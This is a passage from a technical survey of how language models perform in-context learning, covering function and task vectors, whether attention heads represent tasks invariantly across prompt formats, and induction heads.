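They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, as in "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →", so that the pairs no longer showed a consistent relation. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced the output of one head with its mean from the correct prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer *y* rose. The average over tasks and shuffled prompts is the head's average indirect effect:

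$$\mathrm{AIE}(\ell, j) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\tilde p}\Big[\, f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] \,\Big]$$

If the probability of "light" went from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, that prompt would contribute 0.06. Todd and colleagues kept the set *A* of heads with the largest effects, which was 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. The function vector is the sum of those heads' mean outputs, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers:

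$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The same attention heads serve every task, and only their outputs differ. They attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Some also behave as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

For antonyms, the function vector brought GPT-J's accuracy to 48.2%, twice the figure for the averaged residual stream. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector also raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with shuffled answers, from 39.1% to 90.8%. It worked in ordinary sentences too. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym within five tokens 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it. The vector's effectiveness depends on the prompt's layout, however, and *Causality ≠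 Invariance* (2026) found that function-vector heads barely overlap with the heads whose representation of a task stays the same across formats.

Antonyms also rule out a simple explanation. In many word embeddings, adding a fixed offset to one word's vector gives a related word, so a function vector might be just such an offset. But suppose that *v* turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big":

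$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \quad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

One function vector produces antonyms in both directions, so the layers after it must respond to it differently depending on the word. If the same offset turned each word into its antonym and back again, it would have to be zero, which would make the two words identical.

### One vector per example

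Because Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, their vectors do not show how the examples within one prompt combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They summed the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token of a single prompt to get its vector *v*. To isolate example *i*, they masked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query, and summed the outputs again to get *v*ᵢ. They then looked for weights that rebuild the whole from the parts:

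$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each position in the prompt has one weight, shared by every prompt in the batch. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model used for most of the study's main results, the rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones (1 would mean the same direction) and a mean *R*² of at least 0.875.

Some of this follows from how attention works, since a head's output is already a weighted sum over positions. But the weights normally differ between heads and between prompts, and masking an example can also change the attention query. The new finding is that a single set of weights does nearly as well as these varying weights.

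In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues rebuilt each prompt's vector from the example vectors of other prompts, and the cosine similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85 and *R*² 0.70 to 0.80. Most of the fit therefore comes from a direction that all prompts for the task share, and the particular examples account for a smaller part. When they scrambled the dimensions of the example vectors in a second control, the similarity fell close to zero.

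A rebuilt vector can closely resemble the real one and still lack the part that makes the model do the task, so Wang and colleagues also injected the rebuilt vectors into bare prompts. The rebuilt vectors recovered most of the real vectors' accuracy. In a smaller check on two tasks with 20 examples, they reached 82% to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy, although the geometric fit was mostly weaker. The researchers tried a range of layers and strengths for each vector, up to 25 times its original size in the smallest Gemma, and kept the best result. The scores therefore show that the vector's direction carries the task, but not that the vector would work as well at its original size.

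### How earlier examples change the weight of later ones

Tokens in one example can attend to earlier examples, so the model may process the third example differently because of the first two. Wang and colleagues call this contextualization, a term from Bakalova and colleagues (2025). To remove it, Wang and colleagues blocked attention between examples and between the examples and the query, but let the last token attend to everything.

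With ordinary tasks, contextualization mainly evened out the attention. When the model processed ten country-and-capital pairs separately, the heads attended more to the later ones, and the centre of their attention was at position 5.98. With contextualization, the centre moved to 5.44, close to the midpoint of 5.5.

Ambiguous examples had a larger effect. In a past-tense task, "let → let" could also be an example of copying, but "make → made" could not. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with about two ambiguous examples for each clear one. The table gives the fitted weights for five examples in the smallest Gemma model. In the past-tense rows, the second and fourth examples are clear.

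| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, processed separately | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, in context | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, processed separately | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, in context | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In context, the weight of the last past-tense example fell from the largest to almost zero. The first example, also ambiguous, kept a weight of 0.21. In all five ambiguous tasks, the first example's weight in context was between 0.16 and 0.21, perhaps because nothing before it could show that it was uninformative.

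Attention changed in the same way. In past-tense prompts with ten examples, the three clear ones received 61% of the attention to examples in context. When the model processed the examples separately, they received 32%, about what an even split would give them. In some shorter prompts, the heads attended more to clear examples even without context. This difference lies in the examples' keys. When the researchers gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, the heads again weighted examples by position.

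In the test with "Merlion, Singapore", the example fits both "country" and "city", so in the Bayesian answer it changes nothing. An average can come close to that answer by giving such ambiguous examples little weight. If the pattern in the table is general, "Merlion, Singapore" should do more harm at the start of a list than later. The results fit the simplest gradient-descent account less well, because an example's weight in these models depends more on how clearly it shows the task than on how much its input resembles the query.

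### Routing or content

Context could improve the vector in two ways. It could change where the heads attend (through attention queries and keys) or what they take from each example (through values). Wang and colleagues tested this with four combinations. They took the attention queries and keys either from a normal run or from one with the examples kept separate, did the same for the values, and measured the accuracy *F* that each resulting vector gave on bare prompts. With 1 for normal and 0 for separate, the contribution of routing is its average gain under the two kinds of values:

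$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

Suppose accuracy is 0.40 when neither the routing nor the values come from the normal run, 0.60 when only the routing does, 0.45 when only the values do, and 0.70 when both do. Restoring the routing raises accuracy by 0.20 without the normal values and by 0.25 with them, so routing contributes the average, (0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225. By the same calculation, the values contribute 0.075, and the two contributions add up to the whole gain of 0.30.

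For ambiguous tasks, the researchers tested 180 combinations of model, task, and number and order of examples. Routing contributed at least 0.05 in 146 of them and values in 56, but values did so without routing in only 3. For ordinary tasks, neither contributed that much in 48 of 90 combinations. Models therefore seem to need contextualization mostly when some of the examples are unclear.

They also tested what the last token's attention query depends on by corrupting either the examples or the unsolved word when computing the query. In most ambiguous tasks, corrupting the examples shifted attention away from the clear examples, while corrupting the unsolved word mainly lowered the total attention to the examples. Capitalization was an exception, where the unsolved word mattered more.

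### When the vector forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vector builds up steadily as the model reads. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and prompts laid out as "Q:" and "A:", and applied the copying procedure of Hendel and colleagues at several tokens. Copying from the colon after "A", just before the answer, made the model perform the task. Copying from the "Q", its colon, the line break or the "A" itself had almost no effect in most tasks.

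By contrast, once the prompt contained one complete example, linear probes could identify which of 14 tasks the example showed from any of these tokens, almost without error. Differences in vocabulary between tasks made this easier, but the probes remained accurate on tasks that shared a vocabulary. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but in most tasks it is in a form that can drive the answer only just before an answer is due. However, a copy from the question's colon partly worked when the researchers inserted it at the answer's colon.

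More examples made the vector better in 12 of the 14 tasks, up to the limit of 32 examples. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits among three words. In these tasks, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave, possibly because counting needs intermediate results that one vector at one layer does not hold. With more examples, vectors from different prompts for the same task also became more alike in Gemma, but less alike in some Qwen3 models. Averaging would produce the Gemma result, since it cancels out the peculiarities of single examples.

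When an answer had several parts that each required a different task, the vector at the colon carried only the first task. The vector for the next part formed at the comma before it, but inserting vectors at the commas alone did not restore the whole answer. If this finding carries over to the list of landmarks, the vector for "country" forms at the commas after "Niagara Falls", "Colosseum" and "Parthenon", and fades in between.

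*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors arise without special training but are often weak and mixed with information about the query. Adding a training objective that rewards a clean vector at a chosen place makes them stronger.

### Vectors trained directly

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, did without examples in the prompt. They added a vector θ to the residual stream for bare queries and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable, leaving the weights fixed. In other words, they minimized

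$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vectors averaged 83.5% over seven tasks, compared with 37.8% for vectors extracted by a version of Hendel and colleagues' method and 37.3% for function vectors. Prompting with eight ordinary examples gave just under 80%. The learned vectors also worked at the fourth token of the prompt, where they reached 78.4% and extracted vectors less than 3%. They kept some of their effect in late layers.

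A learned vector is trained on correct answers, so it resembles a very small fine-tuning more than a few-shot prompt. It shows what the model can do with one vector in a given place, not what the examples put there. Still, late layers evidently can use a vector if it is the right one for that depth, which weakens one argument of Todd and colleagues. They took the near-zero effect of function vectors in late layers as a sign that a function vector has to trigger nonlinear steps in the middle layers.

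The trained vectors act largely through later attention heads. When Yang and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that mattered most, accuracy fell much further than when they removed random heads. In tests on film reviews, a single linear map from the inserted vector to the final layer reproduced most of the vector's effect. But that task always has the same two possible answers, so the vector may mostly need to make those two answers more likely.

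Another result supports this interpretation. A vector trained to judge whether one sentence implies another scored 46% on a second task with the same two labels, slightly worse than guessing, and at most 1.3% on five tasks with other answers. The vector seems to have transferred the label words but not the ability to choose between them.

### What one vector cannot express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted vector works like a single example, one that mixes the inputs and outputs of the real ones. Their argument starts from simplified transformers with linear attention, which learn a rule *W* from examples by gradient descent. If β contains the mixing weights, the mixed example has input x̄ = Σβᵢ*x*ᵢ and output ȳ = Σβᵢ*y*ᵢ, and one step gives

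$$W = \bar y\, \bar x^{\top}, \qquad W x = \bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector ȳ. A task that goes both ways, such as changing a letter to the opposite case ("a → A, B → b, c → C, D →"), requires *Wx* = *y* and *Wy* = *x*. Both *x* and *y* are then multiples of ȳ, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Then *x* = *Wy* = *cWx* = *cy* = *c*²*x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that one such vector could handle are therefore copying (*y* = *x*) and negation (*y* = −*x*).

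In LLaMA 7B, with ten examples, the results came out much as predicted:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| Copying letters | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

On the mixed task, the vector led to the right letter but often the wrong case. It worked for copying and for antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as negation.

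The failure is real, but if the proof applied literally to language models, it would also rule out tasks that task vectors handle well. A rank-one rule sends every country to a multiple of the same vector, so it could not give Paris for France and Rome for Italy. The later layers must therefore do more than apply such a rule. A simpler explanation is that the vector for a mixed prompt blends "make it upper case" with "make it lower case" and loses which one applies to which input, whereas "give the opposite" is a single procedure that works in both directions. Under either explanation, the full prompt supplies something that a single vector lacks.

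Dong and colleagues then inserted a different vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. On two-way tasks with four examples, LLaMA 13B scored 67.2% with the ordinary prompt, 70.4% with one inserted vector and 72.5% with several. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the arrows after the earlier inputs also contribute to the answer.

### What the vector contributes to "Greece"

A vector extracted from examples of other landmarks and their countries contains nothing about the Parthenon. When an experimenter inserts it at the comma in "Parthenon,", it can indicate that the answer should be a country, but the rest of the model has to supply Greece. The same is true in natural text. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the country-to-capital vector inserted, it continues with Amsterdam. It could not do this unless it had already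 stored the Dutch capital.

The vector might indicate the relation just by making all the possible answers more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-to-capital vector directly into vocabulary scores, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. This resembles the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, which raise the scores of many countries at once. To test whether raising these scores was enough, Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors that gave the 100 highest-ranked tokens the same scores as the real vector did. For capitals, the artificial vector reached 58.1% accuracy and the real one 83.2%, while for antonyms the figures were 4.8% and 48.2%. Raising the likely answers therefore explains much of the vector's effect when the answers are all capitals, but very little when the answer could be almost any adjective.

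The relation can also be separated from the choice of subject, at least for some tasks. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one prompt can ask for the first item, another for the last item, and a third for the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

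With this sum and no examples, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. The same arithmetic failed when the task was to give the antonym of the last word in a list. GPT-J was right 7% of the time with the sum and 25% with ten examples.

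## Whether the task vector represents the task or only causes the behaviour

When an experimenter adds a function vector for antonyms to the bare prompt "big →" and the model answers "small", the result shows that the vector is sufficient for the task, but not that it is necessary. It also does not show that the vector represents the relation between a word and its opposite. For a component to represent a task, its activation would also have to be invariant, meaning that it stays much the same when the wording and layout of the prompt change, and differs when the task changes.

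An imaginary network shows how each property can occur alone. The network finds antonyms both in lists with arrows and in multiple-choice questions.

| Head | What its output signals | Necessary in lists? | Sufficient in lists? | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An answer is due after this arrow | Yes | No | No |
| B, with an identical backup C | Put an antonym after this arrow | No | Yes | No |
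| D | The task is antonyms, in either format | No | No | Yes |

Without head A, the network never starts an answer after an arrow. But A's output is the same for antonyms and capitals, so it cannot determine which task the later layers do. Either head B or head C alone is enough to produce antonyms in a list, and other heads produce them in multiple-choice questions. Head D's output identifies the task in both formats, but no later layer uses it.

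There is also evidence that real function vectors are necessary for the behaviour. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads. But removing heads as a group can hide what individual heads do. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models support the right answer and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, although the same heads could support correct answers in another task. None of these experiments tests invariance.

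### Function vectors change with the format

*Causality ≠ Invariance*, by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, compares the attention heads that cause few-shot behaviour with those that respond to a concept the same way across formats. The seven concepts were antonyms, synonyms, translations, categories ("apple" and "fruit"), cause and effect ("rain" and "wet"), past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: questions and answers in English, the same layout in another language, and English multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Each combination of concept and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

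The researchers ranked every attention head in two ways. One ranking used the average indirect effect, the causal measure behind function vectors, averaged over all the formats. The other used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, which works like this:

1. Run all the prompts and save the head's output at the last token of each.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
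3. Mark a pair 1 if both prompts show the same concept, whatever their formats, and 0 if they don't.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

A head scores well only if its outputs are usually more similar for two prompts about the same concept than for two prompts about different concepts. The invented figures below show the calculation for two heads and four prompts. The prompts cover antonyms and plurals, each in both an open-ended and a multiple-choice format.

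| Pair of prompts | Mark | Similarity in head 1 | Similarity in head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms in the two formats | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plurals in the two formats | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Antonyms and plurals, both open-ended | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Antonyms and plurals, both multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Open-ended antonyms, multiple-choice plurals | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple-choice antonyms, open-ended plurals | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

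Head 1 scores 0.83, the highest possible with these marks. Head 2 scores 0 because its outputs group by format. If the marks recorded a shared format instead of a shared concept, the scores would be swapped.

Opiełka and colleagues call the summed outputs of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, concept vectors grouped mainly by concept and function vectors by format. Function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while function vectors for the same concept had a similarity close to zero when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors also reflected the format, but less strongly, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format type.

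The top heads in the two rankings were almost entirely different, although they lay at similar depths in the network. The table shows how many heads appear in both.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

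The right-hand columns show that the two sets of 100 heads share 28, which qualifies this result. Two random sets of 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten, so invariance and causal effect seem somewhat related. But most heads have a causal effect close to zero, so many of the shared heads probably have little effect, and the few heads with large effects are not the most invariant.

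### What the vectors do to "salty"

The researchers tested how the two kinds of vector affect answers using prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two translations from English to French. After "salty →", the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a 49% probability to the start of "salé", the French translation, and 2% to the antonym "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table shows the largest gains in probability, in percentage points.

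| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions and answers | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French questions and answers | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which are opposites of "salé", so the function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards an antonym, but in French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly pushed it to open a bracket, as it would before giving an option's letter. Function vectors from Spanish prompts also raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, so part of the signal may just mean "answer in a foreign language".

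Concept vectors taken from English prompts also worked in Spanish prompts, where they produced Spanish antonyms. They seem to strengthen the concept "antonym", while the rest of the prompt determines the language. But they steered the model only when the prompt already contained examples of the concept, and had almost no effect on a bare query. The vectors are therefore invariant across languages but not sufficient to bring out the task on their own. The researchers scaled them to 10 to 15 times their original size, a strength they chose by trying several values on antonym prompts. The results show what happens when these directions are strongly amplified, and the model may never amplify them that much itself.

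Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept-vector heads may detect the task and pass the result to function-vector heads, which execute the task. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads may belong to a backup circuit that does little in normal use.

### A shared part could be hidden by the format

Near-orthogonality sounds like proof that function vectors from different formats have nothing in common, but it is weaker evidence than that. Suppose that a function vector of length 1 is the sum of a format part *f* and a concept part *c*, which are orthogonal to each other. If vectors for different concepts in one format have a cosine similarity of 0.90, the format part accounts for about 0.90 of the squared length, which leaves 0.10 for the concept. Now let the format parts of two formats be orthogonal and the concept part be identical in both:

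$$\cos(f_1 + c,\; f_2 + c) = f_1 \cdot f_2 + c \cdot c = 0 + 0.10 = 0.10$$

The two vectors would look nearly orthogonal even though they contained the same representation of the concept. A fairer comparison would first subtract the average vector for each format. *From Stories to Features* (2026) gives some reason to think this could work, at least for a different kind of concept vector. Across 1,036 concepts, changing the format moved the vectors in similar ways, and ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the movement, compared with less than 1% if the shifts had been random.

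Function-vector heads can also affect answers across formats. When Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with scrambled examples, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest gain was 0.02, perhaps because answering a multiple-choice question also requires comparing the options. In each of the six directions between formats, the five most effective heads included at least one of the original top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads.

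A larger transfer experiment supports the same conclusion. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took vectors from prompts with one wording and added them to prompts with another, for 12 tasks and six models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym accuracy was 73.8% when the wording stayed the same and 74.4% when it changed, but accuracy on translation into Spanish fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. Cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly, explaining at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained. Vectors that point in different directions can evidently have much the same effect.

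But every prompt that received a vector named the task, as in "The opposite of X is" or "antonym(X) =", so the vector may only have strengthened information already in the prompt. Nadaf also subtracted the average activation for the same wording without examples, which removes some of the information about format from the vector. None of the prompts was multiple-choice, the format in which function vectors had worked least well.

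### Invariant components that do affect the answer

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". They built function vectors from each kind of prompt and found that only 4 to 7 of the top 20 attention heads were the same. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, but adding the same vector twice sometimes helped just as much, so the benefit doesn't prove that the two vectors contain different information.

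Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose heads differently and got a different result in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted each head's output into vocabulary scores and looked for words that describe the task. For antonyms, some heads gave high scores to "opposite" and "reverse", and for capitals, to "cities". On average, 73% of these lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt contained examples or instructions. Copying the heads' average outputs into bare queries raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they came from prompts with examples or instructions, while outputs from a related task did not have this effect. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance.

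These heads are different from function-vector heads, and they appear to be invariant across prompt formats and sufficient for part of the behaviour. This is evidence against a general rule that the causes of few-shot behaviour are tied to a format. However, the test for choosing the heads was loose, since a head qualified if, in at least a tenth of the prompts, one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on a list of task words. The copied outputs also had to be scaled up, and the comparison did not include multiple-choice questions.

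Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a representation of the task in the residual stream of Llama 3 8B. The model was right 40.0% of the time on prompts with scrambled examples and 66.0% of the time on clean prompts. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions from a clean run into a scrambled one raised accuracy to 60.5%, while copying all the others left it at 40.0%. Within the 73 dimensions, the representations of prompts for the same relation in symbolic, question-and-answer and natural-language formats had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

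This component may represent the answer more than the task, even though it appears to be both causal and invariant. Tang and colleagues chose the dimensions by how they varied with the output vectors of the correct answers, at layer 30 of a 32-layer model, where the answer is probably almost complete. A prompt about Japan's capital should lead to "Tokyo" in any format, so activations at that depth should be similar across formats even if no general representation of "capital" exists.

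### Necessary and readable, but not transferable

A way to separate the task from the answer appears in the work of Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. He studied heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The prompts named the operation, so these are not few-shot experiments, but the same four tests apply to any claim about what a head does:

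- Removing the head damages performance on one kind of prompt more than on others.
- A linear probe can read the task from its output.
- Putting its original output back into the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Moving its output into a prompt for a different operation makes the model carry out the original operation.

In one case, removing five heads from a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about clock times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the most important of these heads while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of this drop. Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer to the addition rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the output came from a prompt with the same operation as the receiving prompt. The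 effect did not depend on the operation, so the head must have carried something general about the context rather than the operation itself.

In the representative cases Quirke reports, all eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests failed the fourth. The clock-time head is in the model's first layer, where heads receive only the tokens and their positions, so it was an unlikely place for an abstract representation of addition. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and he does not claim to rule out a transferable state.

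In his control experiment, adding a function vector raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero even with the vector. A vector can therefore supply a missing task but still be too weak to replace a stated one. Hendel and colleagues did get models to ignore contradicting examples, but they overwrote the whole residual stream at the last token instead of adding to it.

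### What negation and hidden rules show

Function vectors work less well on some tasks than their success with antonyms suggests. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on sentences from reviews. Tasks included finding the negation word and finding its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "not call customer service often", and the model had to copy it out, put brackets around it, or give its last word, "often".

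The researchers took only queries that the models answered correctly with ten examples, removed the examples and inserted a vector. This gave the right answer for the negation word about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3, but for the scope between 0 and 50% of the time. Long answers are harder to produce from one vector, but in GPT-J a function vector had little effect even when the answer was just the last word.

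The vector's success with negation words also doesn't prove that the model represents what negation means. The only answers in the dataset were "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector could do well by making those three words more likely. With ten examples and no vector, GPT-J scored 62.0% on the task and Qwen3 64.3%, both below the 64.7% scored by a simple baseline.

Liu and colleagues found that models often labelled cases correctly but misstated the hidden rule. Applying the stated rules to new cases gave the correct label 50 to 63% of the time, compared with 67 to 83% for the models' direct answers and 50% for guessing. The models never named exactly the right set of attributes, and on average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 of the 7 or 8 available. They gave the right levels for the attributes that mattered 38 to 71% of the time when a rule required all its conditions, and 5 to 24% when one condition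 was enough. When a rule required a certain number of conditions, they almost never gave that number correctly.

Giving models one missing part rarely enabled them to state the rule correctly. But they stated at least 97% of the rules that required every condition when given both the relevant attributes and their levels. Adding one false level to each attribute reduced one model's score from 97% to 31%.

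Since a model may use a rule that it cannot state, we can learn little about the vectors themselves from these results. They do show that a model can have either ability, using a rule or stating it, without the other. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to state rules, it went from stating none correctly to stating 96%, while its accuracy at labelling new cases fell from 64% to 50%.

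### Does a real mechanism have to be abstract?

Opiełka and colleagues' results limit what a function vector can be said to represent, but they are no reason to doubt that it is part of the mechanism. A model that has worked out that the task is antonyms must still produce "sweet" in an English prompt, "sucré" in a French one and a bracket in a multiple-choice one, and something at the last token has to determine which. A vector that combines "antonym" with "multiple choice" does this in one step, whereas a purely abstract vector would need a separate signal for the format. Training rewards correct next tokens and does not require the model to use the same internal code for every layout.

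Format-specific vectors could also help explain why few-shot prompting depends on format. If a model forms a different vector for each layout, some may be weaker or less accurate, perhaps because those layouts were rare in training. Nadaf's results fit this idea. A vector that worked well with its own wording usually worked well with others too (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), so failures came mostly from poor vectors rather than from a mismatch between wordings.

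But differences in format could also act through a shared representation. Yang, Li and colleagues found that lexical task heads had stronger outputs in prompts that led to correct answers, and that strengthening these heads corrected some of the wrong answers. In their prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the middle pair could show a product's maker or its country. Pairs like this weakened the heads for makers and strengthened those for countries. So the dependence on format does not by itself show whether a model has many vectors for a task or one representation that prompts activate to different degrees.

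### Experiments that would decide

An experiment could test whether a function vector contains a representation that works across formats. It would take the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts, subtract the average vector for that format, and insert the remainder into a model given only a bare prompt such as "big →". If the model then produced antonyms, the vector would contain such a representation. The receiving prompt must not name the task. The controls would be vectors for other concepts from the same format and random vectors of the same length.

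Landmarks would make a good test because one query has several answers, depending on the task. A "country" vector from multiple-choice prompts should turn "Parthenon," into "Greece", and a "style" vector from the same prompts should turn it into "Doric". The landmarks used to build the vectors should have other countries and styles, so that the vectors cannot supply the answers. Removing the country vector's component from the model's activations on ordinary few-shot prompts, in formats not used to find the vector, should stop the model from following the examples, but the model should still be able to answer a plain question about where the Parthenon is.

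The two explanations of concept vectors also lead to different predictions about what happens when the concept-vector heads are disabled. If these heads detect the task for the function-vector heads, disabling them should weaken or change the function vector. If they are a backup, disabling them should make little difference in normal use, but they should affect the answer once the function-vector heads are disabled.

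## Which attention heads read the examples

Todd and colleagues chose the attention heads behind function vectors by their effect on the answer. Other researchers have looked for the heads that read the examples by where a head attends, or by how its output changes the scores of the possible labels. Researchers using these different criteria find different heads, and sometimes give them the same name. The best-known of these heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

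### Induction heads

Take the tokens "lamp fish door lamp". An induction head makes "fish" more likely to come next, because "fish" followed "lamp" the first time. This takes two attention heads in different layers, which together form an induction circuit:

1. At "fish", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "lamp".
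2. At the second "lamp", the attention query of the induction head matches the keys of tokens that came after "lamp", so the head attends to "fish".
3. The head copies "fish" through its values, which raises the logit of that token.

One layer of attention cannot do this, because a head compares the current token with each earlier token separately, and before step 1 the vector at "fish" contains no information about "lamp". To find induction heads, researchers usually give a model the same sequence of random tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends from a repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be recalling a familiar phrase.

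Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads and developed little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models acquired the ability too, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

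Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced this measure of in-context learning, and in models without MLPs the heads accounted for almost all of it. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, but they found heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that match more loosely than the definition requires. One head that copies random sequences also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another head attended mainly to "April fish" at the end of a line containing "January bird", because both pair a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. A head like this could solve the foo/bar prompt by finding a similar complaint and copying "bar".

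### Where copying stops

At the last comma of the Parthenon prompt, a literal induction head finds the earlier commas and copies what followed them, "Canada" and "Italy". A looser version might raise the scores of countries in general, as the relation heads in Pythia do, but that would not favor Greece over Spain.

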